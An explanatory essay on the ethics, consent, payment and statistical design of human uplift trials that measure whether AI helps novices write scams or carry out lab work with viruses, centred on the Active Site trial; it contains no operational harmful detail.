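In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. In the first version he published, 26 of 40 continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 that Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments could damage volunteers' self-image and their trust in authority. Telling volunteers afterwards that nobody was hurt doesn't fully solve this problem, because those who carried on have still learned, without agreeing to, that they would continue when they believed they were hurting someone. Milgram replied that 84% of the former participants who answered a questionnaire were glad to have taken part, and only about 1% were sorry. This is reassuring about most of them, although people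 may persuade themselves that an unpleasant experience was worthwhile.

A volunteer in an uplift trial knows that the victim is imaginary and that the researchers want her to behave badly, so she learns more about whether she could harm someone than whether she would. That knowledge can still be unwelcome. Zhang, Amores and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. In the Korean experiment, success was also associated with negative psychological effects.

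Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming carries a special risk because the tester plays the wrongdoer instead of just looking at harmful content. They draw on research about soldiers who have killed and actors who began to confuse a character's thoughts with their own. They also cite a virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment, in which people showed physical signs of stress although they knew the victim was computer-generated. Even volunteers who communicated with the victim only by text showed some stress.

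Pendse and colleagues present no new data, and their comparison with killing in war is remote. They also acknowledge that red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positively about the work. Stress during a session also differs from the lasting change in self-image that worried Baumrind. The evidence justifies precautions in trials with cruel tasks, but it doesn't show that such trials commonly harm people.

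Jerry Burger's 2009 replication of Milgram is a useful model for protecting participants. Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts, because about four in five of Milgram's volunteers who passed that point had continued to the maximum voltage. This let him estimate how many people would obey without letting them believe they had given the strongest shocks. A clinical psychologist ran the sessions and could end them at any sign of excessive stress. Volunteers heard at least three times that they could leave and keep their $50, and they learned within seconds of finishing that the shocks were fake. Even so, 70% were ready to go beyond 150 volts.

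Uplift researchers can likewise stop a task as soon as they have measured the skill. Once a simulated victim agrees to send money, the volunteer doesn't need to empty the victim's account. Burger's screening is harder to copy. Clinicians excluded more than a third of the people they interviewed, so his results come from an unusually steady group. This may matter less in an uplift trial, since real fraudsters are probably not easily upset either.

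Pendse and colleagues also recommend "de-roling", the actors' practice of deliberately stepping out of character after a performance. A volunteer could use a separate login for the task and talk afterwards about how it felt. One red teamer in the *AURA* study liked working from a list of prepared prompts because it reassured her that she hadn't thought of them herself. Researchers can't supply the prompts in an uplift trial, because finding good ones is part of the skill they want to measure. But they can provide a written brief describing an invented fraudster and his aims, so that volunteers can attribute the cruelty to him rather than to themselves.

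Researchers should tell volunteers their individual scores only if they ask. Some would enjoy hearing that they wrote the most convincing scam in the study, but others would worry about it for weeks.

### Legal and reputational damage

A volunteer's search history may contain questions about toxins, crowded buildings or elderly people who live alone. Seen out of context, it could lose her a job or attract police attention. Some searches may also be a legal risk in themselves. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or view information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Taking part in an approved study may well count as one, but the volunteer shouldn't have to be the first to test that in court. Researchers should take legal advice beforehand and give her a letter confirming what she was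 asked to do.

The simplest protection is to keep the work off volunteers' own devices and accounts. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops and phones, which kept suspicious searches out of volunteers' personal search histories. Monitoring software recorded which applications volunteers used and for how long. This was reasonable on study equipment, but volunteers should know about it before they type anything private.

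Several organisations may hold copies of the same conversation, including the research team, the AI developer and the company that makes the monitoring software. The researchers' promise of confidentiality protects participants much less if the developer can keep its own logs indefinitely, so the contract with the developer should cover those logs too.

Researchers can label each transcript with a code and store the list of names elsewhere. Destroying the list protects volunteers best but makes a leak harder to investigate. An independent person could instead hold the list for a fixed period and release a name only under conditions the volunteer has read and accepted.

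In the United States, a Certificate of Confidentiality from NIH generally forbids researchers from disclosing participants' names in legal proceedings unless the participants consent. Studies that NIH funds receive one automatically if they collect sensitive information about identifiable people. Researchers running other studies have to apply, and NIH might decide that a study of fraud is outside its field. A certificate also doesn't prevent data from being stolen or accidentally leaked.

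### Dangerous knowledge and lost time

Volunteers cannot give back the knowledge they gain in a trial, but for most this will hardly matter, because they will forget the details or never think about them again. Some may be troubled by how easy an attack seemed, and someone who studied a particular poison for a trial could come under suspicion if a neighbour is later poisoned with it.

After most deception studies, researchers have a duty to correct any false beliefs they have created. Debriefing is more complicated in an uplift trial, because correcting a volunteer's mistakes could complete her instructions for doing harm. If she believes that a useless method would work, the researchers should normally leave her mistaken. They can tell her the overall result and explain why they won't go through her answers, and the consent form should mention this. Errors that could hurt her are an exception.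 If the AI system wrongly told her that two cleaning products are safe to mix, someone must correct the error before she goes home.

Fatigue and lost time are minor harms, but they affect every participant. The Active Site volunteers gave about 22,600 hours in total, or roughly eleven years of full-time work. Pay makes up for much of this, though some of the students probably gave up another summer job. Review boards tend to concentrate on rare, dramatic harms, but the most certain harm of a badly designed trial is that it wastes its volunteers' time.

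Long written studies, such as Zhang and colleagues' two months of biology questions, are tiring. Researchers can limit the strain with shorter sessions and regular breaks. They can also stop a volunteer from repeating a task when another attempt would add nothing to the result.

### How much to tell volunteers

Full disclosure seems risky. A consent form that lists the most useful steps towards a weapon would itself be an information hazard, and volunteers who know the trial's purpose may behave differently. Some would hold back to avoid looking dangerous, while others would try especially hard to prove that AI is a threat.

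Neither reason justifies hiding that the study is about misuse. A consent form could say: "We want to know whether AI makes it easier for people to write convincing scams. You will play a fraudster. Some of the victims will be old or recently bereaved." This gives a volunteer the information she needs to decide without teaching her anything about fraud. The researchers can leave out which steps they consider most important and what result they expect. This fits the Belmont Report's conditions for incomplete disclosure because it hides no significant risk.

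If the details are sensitive, researchers can ask for consent in two stages. Applicants first read a general description and go through screening. Those who pass learn more at a visit before they agree to take part, and they are paid for the visit even if they decline.

In practice, many researchers worry that detailed warnings will put people off. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who design online tasks with harmful content, 11 who do them, and three representatives of the platforms that host them. Several designers shared this worry, but the workers regarded warnings as essential, and one had abandoned a task because the content was too "brutal". According to *Locating Risk* (2025), which is based on interviews with such designers, policies and platforms rarely help designers disclose risks to workers.

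If people refuse a task once they understand it, the warning has worked. Researchers may then need to pay more, recruit for longer or choose a less unpleasant task. A platform representative in Qian and colleagues' study suggested telling people the odds, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of content. This could help people who would otherwise imagine something worse, as long as researchers have real figures from a pilot.

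Some people can't predict how they will react, even after an honest warning. One worker did not realise that she never wanted to see people getting injured until a task showed her a violent fight. Researchers could therefore start with a mild example and ask for consent again before showing the harder material.

Confidentiality agreements can deter volunteers from reporting risks, so they need a clear exception. Pendse and colleagues note that such agreements may not cover a tester's feelings about the work. The form should say in plain words that a volunteer may always talk to a doctor, a therapist, the review board or the police, and may tell anyone how the study affected her.

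### What withdrawal can mean

A volunteer can always stop working, but she can't undo all of her participation. She keeps whatever she has learned, and the researchers may have good reasons to keep her transcript.

If researchers dropped everyone who left a trial early from the analysis, they could create a false effect. Suppose 30 people in each arm try a task and 6 in each succeed, but 10 unsuccessful people in the AI arm give up in frustration. Without them, the success rate in the AI arm would be 6 out of 20 (30%) instead of 6 out of 30 (20%), and the AI would seem to help even though it didn't. At Active Site, 25 people left early or attended too few sessions. Hong and colleagues kept them in the main analysis and counted them as not having completed the study.

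US regulators allow researchers to keep data they collected before someone withdrew, if the approved plan provides for it. For the analysis, researchers usually need to know only which trial arm a volunteer was in and whether she succeeded. A fair rule would let them keep those two facts but require them to delete the transcript if the volunteer asks by a stated date. Transcripts that contain dangerous instructions may be an exception, because investigators might need them after a leak. Researchers could still remove the volunteer's name from these transcripts and stop using them for research.

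The consent form has to explain all this before the study starts. It shouldn't promise that a volunteer can "withdraw her data at any time" if the team intends to keep some of it.

Participants must also be able to afford to leave. One worker told Qian and colleagues that she had "no option" but to finish a distressing task. Workers wanted at least part of their pay if they stopped because of the content, and some designers agreed. In an uplift trial, the simplest solution is to pay participants by the hour and never ask why they are leaving.

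### Payment

Critics of the Active Site trial have argued that hourly pay doesn't reproduce the motivation of a determined attacker. Someone who tries ten times to revive a dying cell culture earns the same as someone who makes little effort. They want a substantial bonus for success, as large as a review board will allow. If low effort hides the effect of an AI system, the trial could reassure people about a dangerous system, and the volunteers would have taken their risks for a misleading result.

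Boards worry about undue influence, which the Belmont Report describes as an excessive or improper reward offered to obtain someone's compliance. Such a reward may lead people to stop paying attention to the risks. One designer told Qian and colleagues that more money would lead people sensitive to disturbing content to accept it "without even looking back". An applicant who badly needs the money may also hide a history of depression during screening, which defeats one of the main safeguards.

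Ezekiel Emanuel, one of the NIH bioethicists who set out the seven requirements for ethical research, has argued that boards worry too much about high payments. If a board has already found a study's risks reasonable, he argues, the payment can't tempt anyone into an unreasonable study. Low pay can also be unfair to participants. One of Qian and colleagues' workers earned $12.50 an hour for work with harmful content, while several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. But Emanuel's argument is weaker when the risk varies between people. A scam-writing task may be reasonable for most adults but a bad idea for someone recovering from a breakdown, and a large payment makes her less likely to exclude herself.

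Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates three kinds of payment:

| Payment | What it encourages | Main danger | A reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Taking part | Poor applicants may ignore the risks | A fair wage for unpleasant work |
| Bonus for staying to the end | Attendance | People stay when they want to leave | Small, with most of the pay already earned |
| Bonus for success | Effort | Cheating, exhaustion and, at the bench, unsafe shortcuts | Moderate, and spread over several steps |

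Under the FDA's guidance for medical trials, payment should build up as the study goes on, and a small bonus for completion is acceptable if it doesn't pressure people into staying. Hong and colleagues paid a completion bonus but don't report the amount. McKee found that only about a quarter of AI papers with original data from people reported paying them.

An attendance bonus would do little to make the trial more realistic. Active Site's volunteers already attended 95% of the sessions on average, so if they lacked anything, it was effort or persistence at the bench. A success bonus addresses that more directly, but volunteers may badly misjudge its value. Before the trial, forecasters expected 27% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, and about 5% did. A volunteer who shared their optimism would have valued a $10,000 bonus at $2,700, when it was actually worth about $520. Ten payments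 of $100 for intermediate steps would be easier to understand and would reward people who made progress but never finished.

A bonus can get volunteers to work harder, and even a moderate sum may be enough for that, but it can't reproduce a real attacker's hatred or willingness to go to prison. Both arms of the trial must receive the same offer, and volunteers who stop in distress should keep any bonus they have already earned.

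One designer in Qian and colleagues' study proposed not advertising the higher pay for harmful tasks, so that people would read the warning first. Applicants need to know the pay before they agree, but the advertisement could give only the hourly rate, and the researchers could disclose the bonus at the consent meeting after explaining the risks.

### Employees and students

Uplift researchers often recruit the people who are easiest to reach, such as employees at Los Alamos and Scale AI and the undergraduates who made up 81% of Active Site's volunteers. Employees and students can find it hard to refuse to take part, though the Common Rule doesn't list them among its examples of people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence.

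An employee can feel pressure to take part in a study even if nobody threatens her. If her manager announces it in a team meeting, she may wonder how a refusal will look at her next review. Taking part is also a risk, because her colleagues might learn that the task upset her or that she was unusually good at it. Romero-Severson and colleagues obtained written consent from the volunteers in the Los Alamos trial, but we can't tell from a signed form whether they felt able to say no.

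The best protection is to keep managers from learning who took part. Someone outside the company can handle recruitment, consent and payment, and give managers only the overall results. If the work has to happen during office hours, employees who decline should have another assignment of equal length and pay. A platform representative in Qian and colleagues' study suggested letting workers avoid one harmful question by answering five harmless ones for the same money. That would give people extra work for refusing, so it would be a poor model for an employer.

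Lecturers shouldn't recruit students whose work they mark. If a course gives credit for taking part in research, students need an equally quick alternative way to earn it. A biology student who joins a laboratory trial hoping to meet future employers may also put up with more than she otherwise would. Researchers can tell participants that they won't write references based on performance in the trial, and that people who leave early are still welcome to apply for jobs.

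Excluding employees and students altogether would go too far. An unreleased model may be too sensitive to show to outsiders, and students are adults who can benefit from a well-paid summer job. Recruiting either group purely for convenience is harder to defend, especially when the task is distressing and the researchers could recruit outsiders.

### How a board weighs the harms

A board first estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, which depends partly on how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. A frightening hour usually matters less than a month of poor sleep, which usually matters less than a ruined reputation. But permanence alone doesn't make a harm serious, since a volunteer may remember how a scam works for the rest of her life without suffering from it.

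The board then compares the result with minimal risk. Rid, Emanuel and Wendler suggest grading harms on a scale from negligible to catastrophic and comparing each with equally serious harms from familiar activities. This prevents a board from treating a study as dangerous merely because it is unfamiliar. For example, writing a fictional scam may feel much like writing a crime story or playing a villain in amateur theatre, even though it sounds alarming.

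Finally, the board applies the tests of minimised risk and justification by knowledge gained.

### An invented trial of scam writing

Suppose 60 adults, half of them with an AI system, spend three hours writing ten scam messages each. The recipients are fictional, and independent judges rate how convincing the messages are. The computers and the AI system run on a sealed network, so no message can leave. Each file is identified only by a random code. Everyone earns $90, even those who leave early.

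The board makes these estimates for the writers:

| Harm | Chance per person | Expected number among 60 | Severity | Duration | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness or boredom | 50% | 30 | Very slight | Hours | Yes |
| Unease about the task | 10% | 6 | Slight | A day or two | Yes |
| Unwanted knowledge of scams | 5% | 3 | Very slight | Permanent | No |
| Persistent shame or distress | 0.5% | 0.3 | Moderate | Weeks or months | Usually, with help |
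| Serious damage from a leaked record | 0.005% | 0.003 | Serious | Years | Hardly |

The last estimate is the product of three guesses: a 2% chance that outsiders obtain the files, a 5% chance that someone then recognises a particular volunteer from her writing, and a 5% chance that she loses a job or suffers a similar harm as a result. This gives 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 0.005%.

This trial is probably minimal risk. The common harms are no worse than those of a dull or unpleasant afternoon at work, and serious harms are very unlikely. The board might still ask for a clear warning about the themes, a short conversation at the end and a follow-up message a week later. These would be easy to add and could reduce the 0.5%, which is the most uncertain of the figures that matter.

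If the files carry names, anyone who obtains them can identify every volunteer, so the chance of serious harm rises twentyfold to 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% per person. The expected number of people seriously harmed is still only 0.06, but that average reflects a 2% chance of a leak that would seriously harm about three people at once. A board could reasonably conclude that the trial is no longer minimal risk.

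Keeping participants' names in their files adds nothing to the measurement, so the trial fails the test of minimised risk even if a leak is unlikely. If the researchers need names for payment or follow-up, they can keep a separate contact list that doesn't show which file belongs to whom.

If the 600 messages were sent to real people, up to 600 recipients would become research participants, with their own claims to consent and protection from deception. The writers would be trying to fool real people, possibly illegally, and those who succeeded would have more reason to think badly of themselves. If the writers' chance of persistent distress rose from 0.5% to 3%, the board would expect about two cases instead of 0.3. Baumrind's criticism would also apply much more directly, and the trial would need full review.

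The researchers might reply that judges' ratings don't show whether a message would work. They could first collect messages in the sealed system, remove anything threatening or personal, replace the links with harmless ones, and send a small selection to adults who have agreed to receive misleading emails. The writers would have to know before they started that their messages might be sent. This would require fewer recipients, and no writer would choose a victim.

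A trial could protect recipients by falsely telling participants that their scam messages will go to real people. But the participants would then believe they were deceiving someone, much as Milgram's participants believed they were hurting someone. The ethics board should reject this design, because the trial is meant to measure how well people write scams and doesn't need to find out who would be willing to send one.

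## Whether a trial can answer its question

Even a very safe trial is unethical if it wastes its volunteers' time on a question it can't answer. Its result can also do harm. A weak uplift trial will probably find no significant difference between the arms, and a developer or government may then treat the AI system as safe.

A trial can find uplift that doesn't exist (a false alarm) or miss uplift that does (a false all-clear). A false alarm may lead a developer to restrict a useful system for some months until a second trial corrects the mistake. After a false all-clear, nobody has much reason to run a second trial, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone uses the system to hurt people. Behavioural scientists usually guard more strictly against false alarms, but Vaccaro and colleagues think uplift researchers should guard more strictly against false all-clears.

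Two numbers describe the risk of these errors. Alpha, which researchers usually set at 5%, is the chance of a false alarm if the AI system makes no difference. Statistical power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. A trial with 40% power to detect a doubling of the success rate would miss a real doubling six times out of ten.

Pilot studies are an exception, as long as the researchers present them as pilots. In the Los Alamos study, a lead as large as the ChatGPT group's on the first attempt would occur by chance about 26% of the time. With ten volunteers, the study could hardly have measured uplift, but it could show whether such a trial was workable.

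### What the Active Site trial could detect

Before the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete all three core tasks. If so, a trial with about 75 people in each arm would have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Only 6.6% of the control arm and 5.2% of the AI arm completed all three.

Most of the error came from two tasks. In their simulations, the researchers assumed control-arm success rates of 58.5% for molecular cloning and 42% for virus production, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%. Their assumption of 53% for cell culture was close to the actual 55.3%. Outside forecasters expected 12% of the control arm to complete all three tasks, which was closer but still nearly twice the actual figure.

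A low success rate makes the same proportional improvement harder to see. In an arm of 77 people, a doubling from 18.8% means about 14 extra successes, while a doubling from 6.6% means about five, which could easily be luck. A standard approximation gives the power for the one-sided test that the researchers had planned:

power ≈ Φ((p₂ − p₁) / SE − 1.645)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with AI, SE is the standard error of the difference between them, and Φ converts the expression in brackets into a probability. If AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the difference is 0.066 and the standard error is 0.048. The expression in brackets is then about −0.27, which gives a power of 39%.

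| True success rate with AI | Compared with 6.6% | Power with 153 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 13.2% | Double | 39% |
| 19.7% | Triple | 79% |
| 32.9% | Five times | Over 99% |

Hong and colleagues report similar power, about 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a success rate of 12.3% with AI, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. The test they finally used, Fisher's exact test, is stricter than the approximation when successes are rare. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm needed at least 13, more than two and a half times as many, to reach significance.

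### What the result rules out

The AI arm's success rate was 0.79 times the control arm's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI didn't triple the rate of success at the full set of tasks, and very good evidence that it didn't raise it fivefold. But AI could still have doubled the rate or greatly reduced it.

How far the result should change someone's mind depends on the size of the effect they thought possible. Suppose an expert had thought it equally likely that AI made no difference and that it doubled the success rate. The result is about two and a half times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the rate, so the expert's probability for a doubling should fall from 50% to about 28%. If the expert had instead been weighing no difference against a fivefold rise, the probability of that rise should fall from 50% to less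 than 3%.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the AI systems "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That conclusion is fair if "substantially" means a tripling, but too strong if a doubling would also matter. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend avoiding this ambiguity with an equivalence test, in which researchers state beforehand the largest uplift they would consider harmless and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. Active Site's result would have passed this test if the limit had been three times the control arm's rate, but not if it had been twice that rate.

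More detailed measurements can provide more information from the same number of volunteers. In the cell culture task, people with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average over the course of the trial (P = 0.02). Six days might not matter to a wrongdoer with no deadline, but the difference suggests that AI helped in ways the main outcome did not capture.

### Changing the definition of success

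Hong and colleagues changed several thresholds after registering the trial. On the second day, they made it easier to move on from the pipetting task because few volunteers were passing. Before anyone submitted a cloning sample, they cut the required amount of DNA from 5 micrograms to 1, to match what the supplied kits could produce. After the trial ended, they lowered the amount of virus required for success from 100 billion genome copies per millilitre to 20 billion.

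The change to the virus threshold matters most, because virus production was part of the main outcome. The researchers explain that they had given volunteers too little DNA to reach the original threshold, and they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve. They made the change before learning which volunteers were in which arm, so they couldn't have picked a threshold to favour one arm.

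Correcting the threshold was better than counting people as failures for a shortage the researchers had caused, but Hong and colleagues give results only for the new threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines presented at a workshop on AI governance, advises researchers who change a measure or a main outcome to report both the original and the revised analysis. One extra row in a table would have shown readers how much the change mattered. The change might have been unnecessary if staff had first attempted each task with exactly the materials the volunteers would get.

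### How many people each standard exposes

Researchers disagree about how large an uplift trial should be. Vaccaro and colleagues want an alpha of 0.05 and 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as an uplift ratio of 5. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter alpha of 0.005 for new causal claims, because early studies in a young field can set bad precedents. It also advises researchers who have no earlier results to plan for fairly small effects, equivalent to an odds ratio of roughly 2.

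The table shows approximately how many volunteers a trial would need in total if 6.6% of the control arm succeeded. The figures are based on two equal arms, a one-sided test and 95% power, although the guidelines don't specify a level of power.

| Smallest rise the trial must detect | Alpha of 0.05 | Alpha of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 880 | 1,450 |
| Triple | 280 | 450 |
| Five times | 90 | 150 |

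The size of the effect a trial is designed to detect matters far more than its significance threshold (alpha). Active Site's trial, with 153 volunteers, met Vaccaro and colleagues' standard for detecting a fivefold rise, but it would have needed nearly six times as many people to meet that standard for a doubling.

Sponsors have a reason to choose a high threshold, because a trial that looks only for huge effects is cheap and exposes few people. But a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 20% would be well below a ratio of 5 and would still mean 13 more successful novices in every hundred. The threshold should be based on how much extra danger society can accept, and people outside the company should check the reasoning behind it before the trial begins. If detecting the smallest worrying effect would take 900 novices working in a laboratory, the researchers may need an easier or safer task.

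Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, reject this way of planning because they think volunteers differ too much in ability, temperament and motivation for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They would rather observe people closely and record the number and type of mistakes at each stage. This was useful in their pilot, because a success rate alone wouldn't have revealed the red-button problem.

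Differences between volunteers make a trial less precise, but random assignment balances them across groups on average, so they are a reason to recruit more people rather than to give up testing. Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. But a developer deciding whether to release a system does need one, and a detailed description of ten people can't justify telling the public that the system is safe.

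A descriptive study may still need many participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest setting the minimum size of the AI arm at 1 divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure, which comes to 100 people for a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up. They justify this as a way to catch uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but how readily someone gives up doesn't determine how often AI helps. Even if uplift did occur 1% of the time, 100 people would give only a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and a 95% chance would require about 300.

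Close observation also intrudes more on each volunteer, because it records her errors and conversations in detail and not just whether she succeeded. It makes most sense in a small study that looks for where AI helps, followed by a larger trial that measures the effect and keeps less information about each person.

### Accepting more false alarms

Researchers can also reduce the risk of a false all-clear without recruiting anyone, by accepting more false alarms. These are the approximate figures for a trial with Active Site's 153 volunteers and a control arm success rate of 6.6%:

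| Alpha (chance of a false alarm) | Chance of missing a real doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 89% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 20% | 30% |

Suppose researchers test 100 AI systems this way, and 20 of them double novices' success while the rest make no difference. Raising alpha from 5% to 20% would reduce missed systems from about 12 to 6 and increase false alarms from 4 to 16. That is six fewer misses for 12 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, as it surely is for a system that could help someone make a biological weapon.

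If false alarms were frequent, biologists would lose useful tools, and developers might stop taking the trials seriously. A positive result from a lenient first trial should therefore lead to temporary safeguards and a second trial, not a permanent ban. The second trial could use a stricter alpha, and researchers would expose more volunteers only when the first had given them some reason for concern.

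The alpha of 0.005 suits other kinds of AI research better than uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also covers trials of whether AI makes workers or students perform better, where an exaggerated claim could lead to hasty deployment. Applying the threshold mechanically to an uplift trial would make it very hard to warn of a danger. But the guidelines treat statistical evidence as a continuum and allow researchers to call a weaker result "suggestive", so a developer could act on suggestive evidence of danger while requiring strong evidence of safety. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

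Corrections for testing many outcomes raise a similar problem because they reduce false alarms but can also hide a real danger. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

### Tasks that predict poorly

A trial that measures the wrong thing won't answer its question, however many volunteers it has. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run trials in biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labour about the problems they met at each stage of an uplift study. According to the summary in *Principles and Guidelines*, the practitioners described models that kept changing, volunteers whose skill at using AI varied widely, and settings where it was hard to prevent outside help. The interviews are a useful record of what goes wrong in practice, although people who run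 trials may be slower than volunteers or critics to conclude that a trial shouldn't happen.

One solution Paskov and colleagues document is a standardised library of tasks. This could help with the problem of proxy tasks by letting several teams compare results on the same tasks. There is currently little evidence that uplift on one task predicts uplift on another.

The 25% threshold that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest for a valid proxy is low. A proxy that just met it would reduce the typical prediction error by about 13% compared with always guessing the average. That might be good enough for choosing which tasks to study further, but not for deciding whether to release a system.

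Written tasks appear to be poor proxies for laboratory work. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the uplift ratio on the biology questions was about 3.4. Active Site estimated a ratio of only 1.42 for a typical laboratory task, although the models in the two studies were partly of the same generation. The comparison is rough because the studies used different volunteers and scoring, but anyone who had relied on the written result would probably have overestimated practical uplift.

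Checking whether uplift on a proxy task predicts uplift on other tasks would take many volunteers, because researchers need a reasonably precise estimate for each task. Active Site's estimate for virus production ranged from 0.72 to 3.29, which is too imprecise to confirm or refute a prediction. Researchers should do most of this checking with harmless written tasks, since one person can safely attempt several, and save laboratory volunteers for testing whether the written results also hold for laboratory work.

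A task's difficulty matters too. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, since a task that most people manage unaided leaves little room for AI to help. Active Site's core tasks, however, were too hard.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the work into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. If Active Site had given fresh cells to volunteers whose own had died, more people could have tried virus production, and the trial would have yielded more information without extra recruits. More volunteers would also have practised a sensitive skill, but that seems acceptable when the virus is harmless and the alternative is to recruit more novices.

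### Volunteers who don't use the AI, or don't try

A volunteer in the AI arm may hardly use the system. McCaslin and colleagues report that many specialists they interviewed had seen participants "underuse" AI compared with what researchers expected, although some had also seen overuse. In Active Site's trial, volunteers generated anywhere from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) with AI over the whole trial. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a struggling cell culture might have helped the system diagnose the problem.

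A trial is more likely to miss a real effect if some people in the AI arm don't use the AI. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of people who use it, but a quarter of the AI arm ignore it. The AI arm's success rate would rise from 6.6% to 11.5% instead of 13.2%, and the trial's power would fall from 39% to about 28%.

Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture, but underuse may still have lowered their chances of success. The estimate was imprecise, and some volunteers may have asked the AI more questions because they were struggling.

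Most of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees thought that participants in safety tests should have some training or experience with AI. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to an arm, using general examples unrelated to the study's tasks. This is sensible because it teaches people to question an AI system effectively without teaching them anything about viruses. But a determined attacker would have months to practise, so longer training would make a reassuring result more convincing.

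Low motivation also reduces statistical power, because fewer people succeed in either arm. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to log working time, idle time and the number of questions people ask the AI. These records can reveal a lack of effort, but they can't show how a more determined person would have done. Logging also increases surveillance of participants, so researchers should collect only what they plan to analyse.

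### AI use in the control arm

If people in the control arm secretly use AI, the two arms become more alike and the trial underestimates uplift. Of the 76 people in Active Site's control arm, 65 said they had never used AI tools during the study and four said they had done so once or occasionally. The other seven didn't answer. Leaving out the four didn't change the conclusions.

Volunteers reported their own AI use and had a reason not to admit breaking the rules. Even so, the possible distortion is small. If AI doubled success and all 11 people who admitted using it or gave no answer had got its full benefit, the control arm's expected success rate would have risen by less than one percentage point.

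Keeping AI out of the control arm may be harder in future trials, because search engines and phones increasingly include it. Researchers also have to decide what the control arm should represent. If most people already use an AI assistant, a comparison with the internet alone measures what AI adds in total, but not what a new model adds. A developer deciding whether to release that model may learn more by giving the control arm an older one. Researchers could add a third group with no AI, but the trial would then need more volunteers.

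One of the guidelines is to offer the control group access to the AI system after the study, so that they are treated fairly. This suits a trial of a teaching tool, but it fits uplift trials badly because researchers shouldn't give participants a model without safety filters. They can offer extra pay or a course on ordinary AI tools instead.

### How long a result stays relevant

Active Site's last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Luca Righetti notes in his account for METR that companies launched four leading models during the trial. The researchers added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so volunteers had the newest model for only five days. Adding models kept the trial more up to date, but the result describes a changing mixture of systems. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the version instead, which makes the result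 easier to interpret, although it may be out of date sooner.

Paskov and colleagues also give "versioned evaluation infrastructure" as an example of a solution. Researchers who record exactly which model, settings and task materials they used can at least repeat the same test later. But repeating a laboratory trial for every new model would still expose too many people. Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting from benchmark scores, which would avoid this. Their forecasts need an estimated weight for every benchmark, however, and the nine earlier studies in the review had different tasks and participants. A forecast based on so little data could fit past results well and still be badly wrong about the next model.

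The control arm's results don't depend on any AI model, so they stay relevant longer than findings about a particular model. Righetti thinks establishing this baseline was one of the trial's main achievements, because experts had disagreed about what novices could do unaided. The baseline should also make later trials easier to plan. If a future system raised success by 15 percentage points from the same baseline, a trial of Active Site's size would have about an 86% chance of detecting the increase.

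Data from an earlier trial are more useful for choosing the size and difficulty of a new one than for replacing its control arm. Reusing the old control arm and recruiting only people who work with AI would roughly halve the number of volunteers, but the comparison would no longer be randomised. The later volunteers might be more able or have better online sources.

Righetti's proposal to run large trials about twice a year assumes that developers can correct a mistake after release. That assumption holds reasonably well for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies. Before publishing weights, a developer should wait for the result of any trial that might change its decision.

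### Whether anyone uses the results

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti, or about $12,400 per volunteer. He compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two of the written benchmarks that developers use. He thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, since this one took four people more than a year. At the same cost per person, a trial with 880 volunteers would come to about $11 million, but the real figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

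The timing problem is harder to solve. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. Developers can therefore rarely use a trial of this kind to decide whether to release the model it tests. They can still use it to inform decisions about safeguards, or to learn how much to trust the quicker tests they run before each release.

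Righetti reports that the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters, and that several people revised their estimates of current risk "somewhat downwards". He doesn't name them or give their figures. The trial justified a modest revision because it made very large effects unlikely and showed that novices did much worse than expected even with AI. It didn't show that later models were safe, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

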